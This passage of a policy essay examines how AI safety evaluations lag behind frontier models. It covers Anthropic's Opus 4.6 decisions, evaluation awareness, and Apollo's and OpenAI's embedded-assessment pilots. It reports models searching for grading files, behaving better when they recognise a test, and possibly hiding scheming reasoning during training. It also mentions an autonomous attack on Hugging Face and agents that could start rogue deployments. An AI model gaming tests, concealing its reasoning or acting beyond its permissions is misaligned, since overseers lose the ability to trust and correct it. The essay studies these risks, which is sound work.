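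The index also doesn't show whether a test can still set an upper limit on what models can do. If the top five models all scored about 30%, the benchmark would count as saturated even though they failed most of it. The study is useful evidence that many general benchmarks can still distinguish between the best models. It offers little evidence about the private safety tests that companies use for release decisions, and at Anthropic many of those were no longer informative.

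### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Earlier models had done badly enough on automated tests for Anthropic to rule this out fairly easily, but Opus 4.6 passed most of those tests. In one, the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speed-up, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. It used an experimental scaffold that more than doubled its result with the standard one, so better elicitation might have revealed more ability elsewhere too.

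Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around the model. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had given positive answers because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with that view. All five then either said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or took a more pessimistic view. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

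METR criticised this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR thought that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. More importantly, it doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though not negligible. METR also believed people could still build tests that put an upper bound on what current models could do, which suggests that better tests were missing partly because nobody had yet built them.

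Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the model was in a "gray zone" and that its case was weaker than for any earlier model. It still wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The other safeguard for that threshold, ASL-3 security, was already in place. As Apollo had predicted, the company made its decision with the evals it had, but it treated some of its uncertainty as a reason for caution.

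The hacking tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in hacking ability.

### "Dispositive answers"

Later that month, announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded more generally that the science of evaluation was not developed enough "to provide dispositive answers". Some models had come so close to a threshold that the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, although it had expected the result to be clear either way.

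Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

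Apollo had worried that weak tests would let dangerous models through. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt joint action, but it described being unable to persuade other companies and governments to act on ambiguous results. It could respond to its own uncertainty only by adding safeguards.

The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Weak evals were only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to provide the higher-level safeguards alone. Easier commitments also benefit a company under commercial pressure, so outsiders have reason to examine this explanation carefully.

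Anthropic's later documents rely less on single test scores. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed the model's ability to do AI research partly by considering how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report, the trend in a capability measure called AECI, and the company's own measures.

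Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model released in two versions. The version for general use has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which let Anthropic limit the harm users can do even where it cannot measure precisely how likely they are to succeed.

Two months later METR (2026) published its assessment of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one timed model-training task, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Expert judgement had filled in for missing tests in February and was by then a regular part of the evidence.

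### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's 2024 post does not discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Its effect on propensity tests can be large. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real situations of some kind, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of all tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

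By November 2025 Apollo's co-founder was calling models' awareness of being tested a serious problem. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Some models searched for the files used to grade their work. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers reduced the models' awareness and fell when they increased it, which suggests that awareness affected the behaviour.

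Two months later, the problem stopped one of Apollo's own assessments. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no severe misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo believed it would learn little about the model's alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

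The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model and found that counting such remarks can be misleading. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of the institute's test interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it one real and one simulated conversation and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Apollo saw such remarks frequently, so their rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

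METR raised the same problem in its review. Anthropic had relied heavily on invented scenarios, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. METR expected that models could recognise these scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence. It also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides useful evidence, but a developer does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

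Anthropic had some evidence that the effect was modest. Its researchers suppressed internal patterns they associated with the model's awareness of being tested, then reran the tests. They concluded that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than the tests had shown, and still much better than the older Opus 4.1. This approach is promising because it changes the model's awareness directly and doesn't require a perfectly realistic test. But the result depends on how completely the researchers suppressed that awareness. In August, Anthropic still listed as a limitation of its Risk Report that awareness might be more common than it believed.

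### Pressure on the results

Apollo's third reason was that once a test result could delay a release worth billions of dollars, developers would have an incentive to criticise the test, question its legitimacy or even go to court. So far, Anthropic has had little need to fight test results, because it sets its own thresholds and can change them.

In one trial, experts used a model to help plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and assessors counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but later lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to trigger the warning. Anthropic explained that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the new threshold better reflected the difficulties of real laboratory work. The change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged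 6.6 critical mistakes. But a later model whose users averaged three would fall below the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic's reason may be sound, but the company would also have faced the consequences if a model had crossed the threshold it changed.

Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. METR reviewed the sabotage report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR says its only change was to reword one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. For Mythos 5.2, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

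Anthropic's staff were also short of time, so they used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that was testing it. The company warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could use this to influence its own results. It thought the risk was small in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous hidden goals. The speed-up that Epoch hopes for carries the same risk if evaluators use the model they are testing.

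Court cases would make more sense where a regulator decides whether a model has exceeded a limit. The EU has only recently met that condition, because the Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act only four months ago.

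## The proposed remedies and what came of them

In 2024 Apollo proposed closing the gap by paying people to build evals, funding research into how evals work, and giving companies a stronger reason to buy them. A large funder took up the first two proposals within months. A market for evals took longer to appear, and by the time it did, Apollo no longer thought that testing finished models was enough to detect scheming.

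### Paying people to build evals

Apollo Research wrote that running evals is often only a small fraction of the total effort and cost, and gave 10% as an example. The rest goes into deciding what to test, building the tasks and checking that they work, so a funder who pays only for the run leaves most of the cost uncovered. Apollo therefore wanted funding for outside developers of evals, from private companies to individual researchers, and wanted bigger evaluation teams in government institutes and AI companies.

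Apollo published no financial accounts to support the 10% figure, and the share depends on how long a suite lasts. If a suite costs $900,000 to build and $100,000 per run, running it on nine models costs as much as building it. If it saturates after two models, building accounts for more than 80% of the total. Fast AI progress therefore strengthens the case for funding construction, but it also shortens each suite's useful life.

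In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited proposals because it thought capability evals were not mature enough for the role people expected them to play. It gave three reasons. Tests of dangerous abilities were too easy and covered too few risks. Researchers did not understand how abilities grow, or how much a finished model might gain from later improvements. Outside evaluators had too little access to models, and tighter security would make this worse. Open Philanthropy expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project, over six months to two years, and held for-profit applicants to a higher standard. The call recommended *The Evals Gap* and thanked Hobbhahn for comments on a draft, so its diagnosis was not fully independent of Apollo's.

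Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, which Apollo had not stressed. Many existing tests were so easy that passing them showed little about whether a model was dangerous. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that take world-class experts days or more, so that a pass would be strong evidence of danger. Such tests should prevent ambiguous results like the ones Anthropic got in biology a year later.

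Human attempts at 50 tasks this long would cost $960,000, by the earlier estimate. Even a $5 million grant would pay for only about five such sets, leaving almost nothing for designing the tasks.

Open Philanthropy's previous call, in November 2023, funded several tests that the British and American government institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. One was the hacking benchmark Cybench. By February 2026, little more than a year after those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost completely solved it, so it was no longer a useful eval.

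The UK government has funded both evals and shared tools for running them. Apollo Research reported that the UK's AI institute had contracted it to develop evals for deception. The institute also built Inspect, a free framework for running evals, so that other evaluators don't have to write their own framework. It has invited outsiders to propose evals for extreme risks.

More tests can also do harm, because developers can use a public test of a dangerous skill as a target to train towards. Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on how to avoid this. Evaluators can keep the test private, but then outsiders cannot check its quality.

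### The science of evals

Apollo's second remedy was research that would help everyone who builds or uses tests. Its post left several questions for that research to answer:

- How can people design good evals in large numbers and at lower cost?
- Where should capability thresholds lie, and what evidence would show that a model has reached one?
- How can evaluators measure how hard they have tried to draw out an ability?
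- How can they set an upper bound on a model's ability and predict what users will get it to do after release?

Open Philanthropy listed more questions. It asked whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, which advances in tools or prompting should lead evaluators to retest an old model, and whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on one particular test. It also asked how quickly the gains from better elicitation shrink, which Kwa thought would determine whether upper bounds were possible.

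Open Philanthropy cited mixed evidence on elicitation. In one study, fine-tuning improved GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while better agent software made no statistically significant difference. When METR tested o1-preview, however, changes to the agent software improved its results significantly. Evaluators may therefore have to measure the gains again for each new kind of model, which would make a general formula much less useful.

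Some evaluation researchers thought Apollo was overlooking existing work. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, applauded Apollo's January 2024 call for a science of evals and supported its overall message, but added comments on culture, history and "reinventing the wheel".

The warning was reasonable, because other sciences have long studied several of Apollo's problems. Psychologists have methods for checking whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to, and metrology, the science of measurement, deals with error and repeatability. Hobbhahn's 2025 proposal for the EU used principal component analysis, a technique more than a century old. Older fields offer less help with elicitation, because new software could later double an AI model's score, a problem psychologists rarely face when testing people.

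### Creating a market

Apollo's third remedy was to change market incentives. Under a voluntary framework, a company chooses its own tests and can build them itself. A stricter outside test costs money and might reveal a problem that delays a release, so the company has little commercial reason to buy one. Without steady customers, few people specialise in building evals. Apollo praised an Anthropic programme to develop outside evals, but thought incentives had to change across the industry.

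Demand has grown since then. In July 2026 Apollo wrote that outside testing before release had largely become standard practice, which had been far from certain two years earlier. The EU's code also asks its signatories to use outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to companies' internal safety work and says the field that provides it is still relatively new.

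The newest source of demand is the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

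This gives auditors six customers and a deadline, which is more than Apollo could cite in 2024. But the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could hire a firm for a narrow review and still keep its promise, so the deadline alone creates little demand for better evals.

A paid evaluator also has a reason to keep its customer happy. Apollo had tried to rely partly on donations, but in December 2024 it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). In November 2025 it published norms on conflicts of interest, security and the communication of its findings. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had provided its legal and financial structure, and becoming a public benefit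 corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Apollo also began to offer a monitoring product called Watcher. A customer's security team sets limits on what AI coding agents may do, and Watcher blocks or redirects actions that break them. It can also analyse agents' past actions. Income from these customers could make Apollo less dependent on the developers it evaluates, but it also gives Apollo a new commercial interest, because companies are more likely to buy monitoring if they believe that AI agents misbehave. Readers of Apollo's work now have to allow for possible pressure both to understate misbehaviour and to overstate it.

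### From finished models to training runs

*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evals had become Apollo Research's second priority. Its first was now what it called the Science of Scheming, research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models, such as whether training on long tasks makes models more deceptive. Apollo said evals of current models could suggest hypotheses but could not show what the next generation would do. It still planned to run large evaluation campaigns as part of this research.

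A week later Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluation awareness made deeper access necessary, including to models' internal workings. In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) called for outsiders to examine how developers train a model as well as the resulting model.

Apollo reasoned that a scheming model can escape detection only if it never visibly misbehaves when its developers could catch it, and if its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out how it would act in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions even if it met neither earlier in training. Halfway through training, for instance, a model might reason openly about gaining power. Further training might stop the open reasoning without removing the goal, and evaluators who test only the final version would miss this.

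Apollo described three kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | What outsiders examine | What it might reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evals | Versions of the model saved during training | A tendency that appears and then drops out of sight | Rivals could train their own models on large amounts of leaked reasoning |
| Data inspections | Training examples, reward systems and the model's behaviour in training | Whether training rewarded scheming | Assessors learn some of the developer's most valuable secrets |
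| Process reviews | A log of problems the developer saw and how it responded | Whether repeated fixes may have hidden a problem | Nobody knows how much of this kind of correction is too much |

A process review matters because a series of reasonable decisions can have a bad result. For example, a developer who repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant examples may teach it to produce reassuring reasoning without changing the model's goals.

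Apollo thought developers had little incentive to do this work themselves, because they look for faults that make a product worse, and well-hidden scheming may not make it worse. Apollo was fairly optimistic about the burden on developers, because assessors can work during training, whereas testing a finished model can delay its release.

The case for training-run assessments rests more on argument than on results. Apollo was very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody had yet observed a model scheming in the full sense outside an experiment, so nobody could check whether the method would catch one. Developers also want to see expertise before they give evaluators the access needed to develop it. Apollo suggested starting with old training runs, or with the data between two saved versions of a model that were close together in training but behaved very differently.

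The UK AI Security Institute has made a similar but more modest proposal. It suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a developer gives a released model new tools.

By September Apollo wanted evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cited an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo argued that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use powerful models internally long before release, and the danger then depends partly on whether the companies' monitoring works. Apollo said that outsiders could judge this only if they had the same access as employees.

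METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Evaluators could not have reached this conclusion by testing only publicly available models.

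### The OpenAI pilot

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Altman's promise also followed public alarm about the Hugging Face attack. Nine days after the promise, GovAI, an AI policy research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommended that assessments with this kind of access run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns.

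The first version was smaller. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo would send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would study "subversion", or attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. They had four questions:

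- Does training encourage subversion?
- Can evals bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses its models internally?
- Would OpenAI be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers need confident, reassuring answers to all four questions before they can safely continue. Evals directly address only one of them.

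Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how any cuts affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees who are not on an approved list may contact the assessors, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them.

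Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI employees discuss their work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But Mowshowitz thought the access fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge, which looked to Mowshowitz like a retreat.

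OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of starting small, but OpenAI itself had promised employee-like access.

In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo may learn something about the incentives in that part of training, but little about how OpenAI's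 models behave in internal use.

The other assessors have different terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evals. Transluce, a non-profit, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

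Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. This removes one source of influence, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. AEF-1 cannot make OpenAI grant access, but a common format should make it easier to compare evaluators' independence.

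Commercial ties can complicate independence, as they do for Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The arrangement may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire as an independent check.

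### Whether anyone will act on the results

Better evals reduce risk only if someone with power acts on the results. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

Companies have sometimes acted on test results, as when several added biological safeguards in 2025. But Anthropic could not persuade others to act on ambiguous results, and Altman made his pledge after a real attack. Outside assessments can still create political pressure. NPR reported that METR's November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had led some people to call for new regulation.

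Anthropic's experience suggests that better evidence and the will to act are connected. A reluctant company or government can use an ambiguous result as an excuse to wait, which would be harder to do with a clearer test. The result must also arrive in time to affect a decision. Apollo suggested keeping the first training-run assessments separate from release schedules, which should make developers more willing to take part. This separation also means that a worrying result would not automatically delay a release.

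Transluce has a more direct route to people who could act. It will give its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also bring the committee any disputes about access.
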